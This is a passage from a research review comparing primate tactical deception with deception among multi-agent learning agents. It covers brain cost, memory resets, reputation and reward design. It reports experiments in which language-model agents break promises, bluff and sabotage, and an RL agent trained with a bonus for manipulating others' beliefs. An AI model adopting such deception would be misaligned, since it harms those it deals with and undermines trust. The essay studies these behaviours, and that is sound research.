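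McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 individuals, each with a small neural network whose size could evolve. The network decided whether to cooperate in repeated games. Some nodes did the computing and others stored memories of earlier rounds. Offspring inherited the network with occasional mutations, which could change its weights or add and remove nodes, up to a limit of 20. An individual's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for each node, so a larger network spread only if it raised the payoff by more than the added penalty. Ten populations played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50,000 generations. Another ten played the snowdrift game, in which both players benefit even if only one cooperates, so cooperating alone is still better than mutual defection.

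McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes. This selection was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single meeting. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks increased as strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, became more common (a correlation of 0.20). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. As in dos Santos and West's model, intelligence was beneficial only once there was some cooperation.

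Some of the evolved networks were "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected. This is close to tactical deception, because their opening move usually indicates a cooperative partner and so misleads the opponent. But McNally and colleagues did not measure how much of the selection for larger networks came from deceiving or detecting deceivers. Much of it may have come from ordinary reciprocity, which also requires memory. The result supports the claim that social dilemmas can make networks grow, but it is weaker evidence that deception does.

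### Populations that grow where they succeed

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues added one feature of reproduction to reward training. They divided the agents into species, each with its own network, and distributed them over many copies of the environment, called islands. A species that does well on an island has more members there in later episodes.

Let $\mu_i$ be the share of a species assigned to island $i$, and let $\phi_i$ be the average reward its members earn there. The program stores a weight $w_i$ for each island and sets $\mu_i = e^{w_i} / \sum_j e^{w_j}$. Working out the gradient in their update rule gives

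$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\, \mu_i \Big(F_i - \sum_j \mu_j F_j\Big), \qquad F_i = \phi_i - \eta \ln \mu_i$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and the term with $\eta$ keeps a few members on poor islands. Suppose a species is split equally between two islands, where its members earn 10 and 6. The average is 8, so the first weight rises by $\alpha$ and the second falls by $\alpha$. The species becomes more common on the first island only by becoming rarer on the second.

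Crowding can push agents out of habits that would otherwise trap them. In a game called Clamity, each agent starts as a swimming larva and can settle at any time to grow a shell and filter food. Settling at once is safe, but the richest spots are more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone settled immediately, and a bonus for curiosity did not reliably help. In a growing population, shells that touched earned nothing, so the agents spread out and found the rich spots. Agents in a fixed population of 32 also found them, though less consistently, and later went back to settling early. Much of the benefit therefore came from crowding, and changes in population size made it more reliable.

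The method is only a partial substitute for reproduction. Every species keeps a constant total number of members, so Leibo and colleagues describe the method as a model of migration. No agent inherits a variant network, and the networks cannot grow. Neither Clamity nor their second game, about specializing in different foods, tested deception.

Malthusian training could still make a test of deception more realistic in one respect. Dunbar and Shultz objected that exploited animals have little reason to stay in a group. Agents in a simulation usually cannot leave, but under Malthusian training a species exploited on one island would shift towards islands where it earns more. Successful liars would become more common where lying worked, and could then run short of victims. Deception that survived these conditions would be better evidence than deception among agents forced to stay together.

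### What a brain has to earn

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its daily energy intake, according to *From fossils to mind*. In children it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy at the peak of its development. An animal cannot reduce its brain's energy use when food is short, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, and interrupting the energy supply generally does lasting damage. A larger brain therefore has to provide enough extra food, safety or offspring to make up for the extra energy it uses, even in bad years.

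An artificial agent loses no reward for having a network of a billion weights rather than a thousand, although the researcher pays for the extra computing. This amounts to setting the cost $d$ to zero in dos Santos and West's condition for the spread of cognition. Purely exploitative cognition would then spread in any cooperating group except one made up of clones.

The best-known model of the whole arms race includes such a cost. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals who inherit two traits from their parents. Learning ability $a$ determines how easily an individual learns a strategy, and cerebral capacity $c$ determines how many it can hold. Strategies are not inherited. Males occasionally invent one, learn others from the rest of the population, and sometimes forget them. Each strategy adds to a male's competitive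 strength $m$, and the more powerful ones tend to be harder to learn.

Males use their strategies in contests. The probability that male $i$ beats male $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(m_i - m_j)}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much an advantage in strength matters. A male's chance of fathering the next offspring is proportional to $f_{\max}\, p^{\lambda}$, where $p$ is the average share of contests he wins, $f_{\max}$ is the number of mates available to a male who wins them all, and $\lambda$ is set so that an average male has one mate. The cost of a brain enters through the probability of surviving to adulthood. With Gavrilets and Vose's values, this is

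$$v = e^{-(a^2 + k^2)/8}$$

where $k$ is capacity as a share of its maximum, and $a$ also runs from 0 to 1. Even the largest possible brain therefore lowers survival only to 78%. The possible benefit is much larger. Suppose a male knows four more strategies of average strength than his rivals, who are all equal. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $f_{\max} = 10$, he wins about 73% of his contests and fathers about 3.5 times as many offspring as an average male.

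Despite this, neither capacity nor learning ability increases for thousands of generations. Each is useless without the other, and both are useless until there is something to learn from others, so either alone only lowers survival. Chance eventually brings the two together, typically after 5,000 to 25,000 generations, and both then rise rapidly along with the number of strategies in circulation. Gavrilets and Vose attribute the eventual end of this growth to the survival disadvantage of large brains, but only learning ability settled well below its limit. Capacity kept rising until it was close to the maximum that the program allowed. When Gavrilets and Vose reduced $f_{\max}$ from 20 to 5 in one set of runs, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5 out of 64, and learning ability from 0.36 to 0.30.

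Under these assumptions, the model shows that competition for mates can produce runaway growth in intelligence at a plausible speed. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a strategy in the model is a number that helps a male win and could equally represent skill at fighting or making tools. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses the same model to illustrate that runaway growth need not depend on any particular kind of learned skill.

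Ordinary reward training has neither the mating contests that drive growth in this model nor the penalty on brains that opposes it. If the model had no such penalty, a mutation in either trait alone would do no harm, so the long wait would probably be shorter, and nothing would stop learning ability from rising past halfway.

The amount of energy a brain needs can also change which explanation of brain growth looks best. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model around this energy requirement. According to The Scientist's *what made human brains so big*, environmental challenges accounted for about 60% of the increase in human brain size in the model. More cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on the brains of others. The psychologist David Geary called the conclusion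 surprising and "likely premature", and questioned whether the model captured how hard it is to live in groups.

### Mind-reading in seven species

A species may lack sophisticated deception because it cannot get enough energy to support the necessary brain, however useful deception would be. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) compared this explanation with one based on social demands in *Reading wild minds*. They tested 39 animals from seven species, including lemurs, macaques, gorillas and chimpanzees. A familiar keeper hid food in one hand, and the animal had to choose a hand. A computer program chose where the keeper hid the food in each of 60 rounds. One version chose the same hand 65% of the time. Another predicted the animal's choice from its past choices and put the food in the other hand. A third assumed that the animal was itself trying to predict the keeper's choices.

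Devaine and colleagues then fitted ten models of learning to each animal's choices. In four of them, such as simple trial and error, the animal treats the keeper's moves as mere events, while in the other six it treats them as intentional responses to its own behaviour. The estimated probability that a species learned in the second way ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. It correlated with brain volume (0.75), but only weakly and not significantly with group size (−0.22). The researchers conclude that general mental capacity limits mind-reading, whatever made the brain large.

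The evidence is suggestive, but seven species is a small sample, and the difference between the two predictors was only marginally significant ($p = 0.07$). Group size is also a crude measure of social demands. The larger-brained species did worse at the game, often behaving as if the keeper were cooperating with them, perhaps because keepers fed them every day. The study measured how animals read an opponent trying to outwit them, not whether they could deceive one.

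If Devaine and colleagues are right, free capacity is a serious disanalogy. An agent with a large network could learn to track what its victims see as soon as a game rewarded it, even if the same ability would never benefit a primate enough to outweigh the burden of a larger brain. This increases sophisticated deception in particular, since simple deception such as a false alarm call needs little brain. It is an incentive effect because it removes a burden that could outweigh the ability's benefits. However, free capacity can be small. The networks in Malthusian training had a layer of 32 units and a memory of 64, and a network that is too small would suppress the same kinds of deception.

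To test the claim about brain growth, a researcher could combine the two kinds of experiment. McNally and colleagues' networks could change size but did not learn during their lives, while Leibo and colleagues' agents learned but could not change size. In the new experiment, agents would inherit the size of their network, learn by reward during their lives, and lose some fitness for every unit in the network. Some populations would face rivals, and in others agents would forage alone. If social competition drives growth, networks should become larger among rivals than among lone foragers with the same penalty per unit. Raising the penalty would then show which deceptions disappear first. Choosing a realistic penalty would be hard, because a simulation has no natural conversion between food and computation.

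## Resets between episodes and the absence of reputations

A primate that cheats a companion will probably meet that companion again the next day, which is why Whiten and Byrne expected deception in lasting groups to be subtle and rare. Artificial agents usually don't face this risk, because the reset at the end of an episode clears their memories. An agent that was tricked won't recognize the trickster when they meet again.

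### What a reset erases

An agent's memory is separate from its weights. In many networks, the memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step, and in a language model it is the text of the interaction so far. A reset clears this memory but leaves the weights unchanged. Training averages over many encounters, so the weights reflect the average opponent and contain no record of a particular one.

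Suppose a receiver in the bush game meets ten senders, one that always lies and nine that are honest. If the receiver can't tell them apart, it learns that signals are right 90% of the time, and its best policy is to follow all of them. The liar then succeeds every time. Its lies make the receiver trust all signals less, so they mostly harm the nine honest senders. In a primate group, the receiver could work out which companion was lying and ignore only that one.

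If the same opponent always appears under the same label, however, training can build a response to that label into the agent's weights, as it did for the 64 agents in Rosseau and colleagues' network game. This takes many episodes and captures only the opponent's habits, so the agent still can't hold a particular act against the opponent in the next episode.

### Memory, identity and gossip

A reputation is information about an identified individual's past conduct that affects how others later treat that individual. An environment can have some of the several features that contribute to reputation without having the others.

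| Feature | What it lets a victim do |
|---|---|
| Memory within an episode | Stop cooperating with the cheat until the next reset |
| Memory across episodes | Hold the act against the cheat after a reset |
| Stable identities | Know which individual to hold it against |
| Gossip | Warn others who have not dealt with the cheat |

Reputations are hard to form unless agents remember earlier episodes and keep the same names across them. Gossip, which *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) defines as exchanging positive or negative information about absent individuals, matters most in large populations. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that when strangers meet only once, their cooperation has to rest on a shared reputation system rather than on repeated dealings.

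Nonhuman primates recognize and remember their companions, but they cannot tell each other about them. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes that cooperation based on other agents' experiences is rare outside humans, because keeping track of everyone's reputation is mentally demanding. An experiment that adds gossip may therefore resemble a human village more than a primate group.

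### Cheats who hide and cheats who don't

Records of past conduct discourage open cheating, but they also create a reason to hide it. McNally and Jackson built a simple model of this trade-off. Individuals from a very large population meet in pairs and repeatedly play the donation game, again with cost $c$ and benefit $b$. Each individual follows one of three fixed strategies. Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with cooperative partners. Honest defectors never cooperate and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never cooperate, but they incur a cost $d$ to conceal it, for example by cheating only when nobody is watching.

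Conditional cooperators sometimes make mistakes, and they cooperate with honest defectors in a proportion $s$ of interactions. They fail to recognize a deceiver with probability $q$. When they do recognize it, they still cooperate in a proportion $s$ of cases, so a deceiver receives cooperation in a proportion $q + s - qs$ of its interactions with them. If $x_{CC}$, $x_{TD}$ and $x_{HD}$ are the shares of conditional cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors in the population, their average payoffs per round are

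$$\pi_{CC} = (b - c)\,x_{CC} - c\,(q + s - qs)\,x_{TD} - c\,s\,x_{HD}$$

$$\pi_{TD} = b\,(q + s - qs)\,x_{CC} - d$$

$$\pi_{HD} = b\,s\,x_{CC}$$

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$. In a population almost entirely of conditional cooperators, each cooperator earns $b - c = 1$. An honest defector earns only 0.3, so it cannot spread. A deceiver receives cooperation 84% of the time and earns $1.26 - d$, where $d$ is the cost of deception, so deceivers invade if $d$ is less than 0.26.

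Under these conditions, deceivers do better than conditional cooperators in any mixture of the two, so they spread until none of the cooperators they exploit remain. Each deceiver then earns $-d$, because it still loses $d$ by hiding its cheating, although nobody is left to fool. Honest defectors earn 0 in the same population, so they take over. If conditional cooperators are better at spotting deceivers, with $q = 0.5$, a deceiver receives cooperation only 60% of the time and earns $0.9 - d$. This is less than the 1 that cooperators earn with each other, however small $d$ is, so deceivers cannot invade.

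With a fixed $q$, deceivers either fail to spread or cause cooperation to collapse. For deceivers and cooperators to coexist, deception has to work less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that this happens as cooperators meet more deceivers and learn to recognize their tricks, and they model it by setting $q = 1 - x_{TD}$. A rare deceiver then fools almost everyone and earns $b - d$, which is more than a cooperator's $b - c$ as long as $d < c$. As deceivers multiply, their advantage shrinks and eventually disappears.

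With the same $b$, $c$ and $s$, and a deception cost of 0.2, the population settles at about 68% conditional cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both earn about 0.56, while an honest defector would earn about 0.20 and so cannot invade. If deception costs 0.3, the deceivers' share falls to about 19%. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) presents a related model in which cooperators, open defectors and deceitful defectors can instead coexist by displacing one another in a cycle.

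In multi-agent training, victims that keep learning can provide the feedback necessary for coexistence. Freezing the victims, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did at first, removes that feedback.

### When nobody keeps records

McNally and Jackson do not discuss resets, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of their results. Subtracting an honest defector's payoff from a deceiver's gives what a cheat gains by hiding:

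$$\pi_{TD} - \pi_{HD} = b\,q\,(1 - s)\,x_{CC} - d$$

If nobody keeps records, cooperators cannot tell an open defector from anyone else, so $s = 1$. Among agents that still cooperate, open defection then earns $b$, while hidden defection earns only $b - d$. Resets therefore remove both the penalty for open defection and the reward for hiding it.

The table shows how this happens as records get worse, using the payoffs of a single cheat among conditional cooperators, who earn 1 each, with $q = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$.

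| Cooperation with open cheats ($s$) | Open cheat earns | Hidden cheat earns | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.30 | −0.20 |

A real experiment's position in this table depends on the length of its episodes. Suppose agents remember past encounters within an episode, recognize one another, and cooperate with each new partner until it openly cheats them. An open cheat then gets cooperation once per partner per episode. If each pair meets five times between resets, $s$ is 0.2, the same as in McNally and Jackson's example. If each pair meets twice, $s$ is 0.5 and hiding still gains 0.40. $s$ reaches 1 only when partners meet once or cannot recognize each other. Resets therefore weaken the incentive to conceal cheating most in environments with short episodes or anonymous agents, while much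 of that incentive can survive in long episodes among recognizable partners.

Partial records have a similar effect. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each learner sees its partner's reputation, good or bad, only with a certain probability, and otherwise treats the partner as good. If learners cooperate with every partner they take to be good and no others, a learner with a bad reputation still receives cooperation whenever its partner doesn't see that reputation. If the chance of not seeing it is 20%, $s$ is again 0.2.

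If the program keeps a perfect record of everyone's conduct and shows it to all agents, deceivers can't fool anyone, so $q = 0$ in the formula and a cheat that hides its conduct loses $d$ for no benefit. Concealment is worthwhile only when agents keep the records themselves, as primates do, and a cheat can evade those records. A researcher who corrects for resets by giving agents an infallible reputation score therefore removes one condition that suppresses concealment but adds another.

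Some concealment does not depend on records. A subordinate gelada that mates quietly avoids an attack from the leader that would otherwise come within minutes. A training environment can include immediate punishment of this kind however often it resets. Resets instead remove the reason to protect one's standing for later.

Resets also affect what agents can learn. Victims start each episode with no memory of past tricks, so an agent can practice an opening trick thousands of times on victims that can adapt only through changes to their weights. But it cannot discover a deception that takes longer than an episode, such as helping a partner for months before betraying it. Like the incentives, both effects favor crude deception over patient deception.

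### Cooperative primates and deception

McNally and Jackson derived a prediction about living primates from their model. If conditional cooperation rewards hidden cheating, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often, provided that deception becomes less effective as it spreads.

To test this, they added later reports to Byrne and Whiten's catalogue of deception records. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They had data for 24 species, including four apes and three prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. Their regression also included the number of papers on each species and the neocortex ratio, which compares the size of the neocortex with that of the rest of the brain, and it corrected for shared ancestry.

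Among free-ranging animals, more cooperative species deceived more often ($\beta = 0.96$, $p = 0.010$). The result held when the analysis included captive animals ($\beta = 0.72$, $p = 0.005$). The neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either case ($p = 0.20$ and $p = 0.93$), and replacing it with neocortex volume changed the results little.

This supports the model only weakly. The deception data are mostly anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the analysis initial support. The cooperation score does not distinguish daily food sharing from occasional food sharing. Causation is also uncertain, since animals that spend more time in close contact may both cooperate more and give observers more chances to see them cheat. The test does not check whether deception becomes less effective as it spreads, which the prediction requires. A sharper test would be whether forms of cooperation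 that require greater sacrifice attract more deception, as the model also implies.

If the result holds up, a training environment without conditional cooperation would lack one of the main things primates deceive one another to get.

### Giving learning agents a past

Agents do not automatically develop reputations in environments that make reputations possible. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies two problems that a population has to solve together: how to treat a partner with a given reputation, and which conduct earns which reputation. A "bad" label is a weak deterrent if half the population assigns it at random. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment* reports that learners can fail to cooperate even with a centralized reputation scheme that should work in theory.

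In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), agents learned to track reputations, but only when training made them uncertain about one another's social preferences and often matched them against past versions of their policies. Finding no hidden cheating after ordinary training is therefore hard to interpret, because reputation-based cooperation may have to emerge before a hidden cheat has anything to exploit.

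Telling agents who they are dealing with can make cooperation less likely. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds per episode. Each learner spent half its episodes with another learner and half with opponents following simple, randomly chosen strategies. The agents remembered the current episode but received no identifiers, and they learned to cooperate. When the program revealed at the start which strategy the opponent followed, or that it was another learner, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection.

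Weis and colleagues attribute this to adaptation within the episode. An agent that has to work out what type of opponent it faces adapts as it plays, and another agent can exploit that by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When both agents do this, they push each other towards cooperation. If a label identifies the opponent immediately, the agent has no need to adapt and can't be steered in this way. The label is not a reputation, because it identifies the opponent's type without recording its past behaviour. The steering is close to what the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis describes, although it involves no misleading signals, and it developed without any memory beyond the current episode.

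In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn how to judge one another. Ten agents played donation games in episodes of 50 steps. Each formed opinions of the others from its last two interactions with them and from its neighbours' opinions. All reputations were reset to zero at the start of every episode, so agents kept only their learned method of judging. These agents cooperated, whereas agents with no reputation system, trained with the standard method PPO, learned to defect. Cooperation fell substantially when the researchers removed neighbours' opinions, and did not emerge when they removed judgments based on direct experience.

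In a mixed population, one such agent exploited unconditional cooperators a little by cooperating slightly less with them. Song and colleagues argue that it did not exploit them fully because other agents would have heard about it. Reputation should restrain a cheat in a primate group in roughly the same way, though the restraint here came partly from gossip.

Under the norms that emerged in fully connected networks, however, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had previously defected against. That looks more like taking turns than punishing cheats, so it is unclear whether a cheat would have gained anything by hiding its conduct from these agents.

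Human groups give clearer evidence that identity matters. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Clean Up, the game of apples and a polluted river, in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, a player's companions all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. People cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable, largely by taking turns at the river.

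Artificial agents with separate networks showed the same difference. But Hughes and colleagues had given them an extra reward term that mainly penalized an agent for cleaning less than the group average. The anonymous condition corrupted the information that term relied on, so the agents' response to anonymity was partly built in, unlike the human participants' response.

Reputation can also work by changing what agents learn. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation raised cooperation by changing how much weight agents gave to different sources of information, without directly rewarding cooperative acts. In such a population, a cheater with a good reputation might influence what others learn as well as how they treat it.

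These experiments show that records can support cooperation, as McNally and Jackson argue, but they provide almost no evidence on the second half of that argument, that records then make concealment worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues' program measured each agent's cleaning and displayed the true figure. Song and colleagues' agents automatically passed on the same opinions that guided their own actions, so none could privately distrust a partner while praising it to others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) lets its language-model agents gossip in open-ended messages, which leaves room for slander and flattery. The field lacks a learning experiment in which agents form their own records from what they happen to see, and a cheat can choose to act when no other agent is watching.

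### Deception among agents that remember

Researchers have measured deception more often in language-model agents, whose memory consists of text in the prompt. These models do not update their weights as they play, so the experiments show how models with existing habits respond to records in the prompt, not how deception would emerge through training.

A longer memory can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. With no memory, the models often refused to cooperate. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher as memory grew. In the other 18, it peaked with a short memory and then declined. One model cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 20.6%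 when it could see 80.

A single defection could trigger retaliation, and agents with a long memory could still see the whole exchange. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation of the same length, much of the cooperation returned. Better memory might therefore reduce hidden cheating by making agents so unforgiving that few cooperators remain to exploit, an effect that McNally and Jackson's model leaves out. The decline in cooperation may occur only in agents that reread every past move verbatim, which no primate does.

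*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tracked broken promises over ten rounds. In each round, five agents privately planned a move, announced one publicly and then acted. After seeing the results, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and used these ratings in their next plans. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 97–100% of their promises in the first round, but only 1–10% by the ninth. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and are tempted to order the expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke 90–100% of its promises throughout.

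The decline fits the idea that lies hurt the liar once others remember them, but every group had memory, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reputation from the effect of learning how the game works. Broken promises are also a poor measure of tactical deception. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which saved its companions money.

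In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating reputation by switching it on and off. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini managed resources, attacked their neighbours and announced whom they would attack next. With reputation on, each agent saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours' past announcements had been. Agents lied in 44% of announcements when they did not have permission to lie, and in 65% when they did. Most lies were empty threats or named the wrong target.

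Reputation left the overall rate of lying almost unchanged, but it reduced the lies in which an agent promised peace and then attacked. It also cut the share of runs in which the shared resource ran out from 13% to 0%. One would expect reputation to reduce betrayals in particular if records mainly deter the lies that victims most resent. The evidence is thin, though, because betrayals made up at most about 2% of announcements to begin with. The program also calculated each agent's truthfulness from its actual attacks, so no agent could protect its reputation by hiding a lie.

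The memory that a reset removes is most like memory carried from one game to the next. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play The Resistance: Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. The agents kept the same names from game to game, and in most games they also had notes on how each player had behaved before. In a series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations joined about 46% more mission teams than the two with the worst.

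In a separate comparison, the saboteurs won 40 of 60 games when agents had notes from earlier games and 48 of 60 when they did not. This suggests that memory made deception harder, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The setup also differs from primate life in two ways. Agents learned everyone's true role after each game, so no deceiver could stay undetected for long, and the program assigned new roles at random, so having been a saboteur in the last game did not make a player more likely to be one in the next. Impressions of a player's style did carry over. Agents described the same player as "straightforward" far more often after games in which it had been loyal, which would give a skilled saboteur a reason to imitate its own honest manner. By the thirty-fifth game, one agent was warning the others that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player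 had since become a saboteur.

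## Rewards chosen by a designer

In most multi-agent training, a researcher writes the reward function, which sets how many points each agent gets for each event. An agent can change how it pursues points, but *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes the reward function itself as a property of the environment that agents cannot alter.

Primates act on what natural selection made pleasant or frightening to them, not on a direct reward for offspring, and these motives lead to reproductive success only on average. Male chimpanzees, for example, build coalitions by grooming one another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that grooming stimulates the brain chemistry of bonding, which in mammals evolved from the bond between mother and infant. Coalitions affect a male's rank, and rank affects how often he mates, but he can enjoy being groomed without knowing any of this.

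This loose link could make deception either more or less common. An animal attached to its partner has a reason not to cheat it, even when cheating would bring more food, so agents without attachments should deceive more. But evolved motives also give a deceiver something reliable to exploit. A monkey will still fear leopards after a few false alarms, whereas a victim trained only on points will learn to ignore any signal that loses it points. Both effects are plausible guesses, and their relative size is unknown.

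### How directly a reward asks for deception

The most direct designs reward an agent when others form false beliefs about it. A less direct design, used in Lowe and colleagues' physical deception task, penalizes an agent for the success of a rival that lacks information the agent has. This reward isn't defined in terms of beliefs, but keeping the rival ignorant is an obvious way to increase it. The least direct designs reward only food or points, so agents learn to deceive only if deception earns them more.

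A bonus for causing false beliefs in other agents directly increases the incentive to deceive. If agents learn to deceive to earn it, the experiment shows that their networks can learn deception, but not that group life would have made deception worthwhile. Failure would be more informative, because agents that don't deceive even when rewarded for it probably can't learn how.

### Paying an agent to be misread

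In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents with and without such a bonus. In the main version of their game, four blue soldiers, one green and one red move around a grid. The blue soldiers know where a general is and win by dragging the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier wins by finding and shooting the general. The green soldier is neutral and earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on. The soldiers cannot send messages, so they can mislead one another only by how they move and shoot.

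Red scores 10 points for killing the general, −10 if blue completes the rescue, and 5 if time runs out. In four training runs, red received only these points. In another four, it also received a bonus that Aitchison and colleagues call Bayesian belief manipulation. The bonus for an action $a$ is $-\ln \rho$, where

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ is the probability that a soldier from team $z$ takes action $a$ in situation $h$, and $P(z)$ is the observer's prior belief that this soldier belongs to team $z$. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the observer's belief that the soldier is red by $\rho$. The bonus is therefore positive for actions that lower this belief and negative for actions that raise it.

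Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The table compares two actions, using invented probabilities.

| Action | If red | If green | If blue | $\rho$ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots towards the general | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.57 | 0.71 | −1.27 |
| Walks up to a tree | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

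The situation $h$ is red's estimate of what the observer thinks red has seen, rather than what red has seen. If a blue soldier knows that red can see the general, a shot in that direction gives red away, but if the soldier doesn't know this, the same shot may look harmless. The bonus therefore rewards concealment fitted to what a particular observer knows, which is the more demanding kind.

However, during training red gets help that no primate gets. A separate part of its network learns to predict what the other soldiers believe about red, and the training program corrects these predictions using those soldiers' actual outputs. Red no longer needs this part after training.

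The bonus seems to have made red harder to identify. On average, blue soldiers assigned a probability of 0.617 to the other players' true teams when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue soldier could reach 0.659 from the team sizes alone, and conclude that deception left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the 95% intervals are about ±0.08 and ±0.07, so this conclusion is uncertain.

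The bonus helped red only a little in the game itself. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and the difference appeared only at the end of training. The paper doesn't report win rates, but the scoring rules imply that red lost between 91% and 94% of its games without the bonus, and between 81% and 86% with it.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception either benefits red less than they expected or is hard to learn. Red's higher score with the bonus slightly favors the second explanation, since it suggests that some useful deception existed that red did not learn without the bonus. But the bonus may also have improved red's play in other ways. A researcher could test this by removing the bonus after red has learned to deceive and continuing to train it on points alone. If red kept deceiving, deception was hard to discover, and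 if it stopped, deception was not worth the effort.

The neutral green soldier learned to disguise its team, although it earned points only for wood. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that as red learned to pass for green, blue became hostile to green soldiers, so green had to hide its team. If so, rewarding one agent for deception can lead another to deceive even though it is not directly rewarded for it. A researcher who looked only at green's reward could mistakenly conclude that its deception emerged on its own.

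### How much conflict a lie needs

A designer who rewards only food still decides how much the agents' interests conflict. In the bush game, suppose the fruit is equally likely to be in either bush. With probability $\lambda$ the sender is friendly and is rewarded if the receiver finds the fruit. Otherwise it is hostile and is rewarded if the receiver goes to the empty bush. The receiver can't tell which kind of sender it has met.

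If the receiver follows every signal, friendly senders tell the truth and hostile ones lie. The receiver then finds the fruit with probability $\lambda$, compared with 1/2 if it guesses. It should therefore follow the signals when $\lambda$ is above 1/2, and a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of all messages will then be successful lies.

With $\lambda = 0.9$, a hundred meetings include 90 true signals and 10 lies. The receiver finds the fruit 90 times if it follows every signal but only about 50 times if it guesses, so it keeps following the signals and all 10 lies succeed.

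With $\lambda = 0.4$, a receiver that followed every signal would find the fruit only 40% of the time, so it would do better to go to the bush the sender didn't name. But once it does that, friendly senders gain by naming the wrong bush and hostile senders by naming the right one, so the receiver again succeeds only 40% of the time. Because no way of responding to the signals is stable, the receiver ends up ignoring them, and lies can't mislead it.

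| $\lambda$ | Receiver's best policy | Receiver finds the fruit | Messages that are successful lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Follow | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | Follow | 90% | 10% |
| 0.6 | Follow | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | Ignore | 50% | 0% |

More conflict increases deception up to a point and then eliminates it. In the earlier version of the game, where only one agent could eat, $\lambda$ was 0. Lies can succeed in that version while both sides are learning, but not at equilibrium. Group-living primates share some interests, such as avoiding predators, so a purely competitive game probably suppresses lasting deception by signals.

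The threshold is one half only because the receiver gains as much from a true signal as it loses from a false one. If a monkey gains 10 by heeding a true alarm and loses 1 by heeding a false one, it should respond as long as more than one alarm in eleven is true. A designer who makes false alarms harmless and missed alarms deadly therefore allows far more lying than one who makes them equally harmful.

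### When the receiver knows the bias

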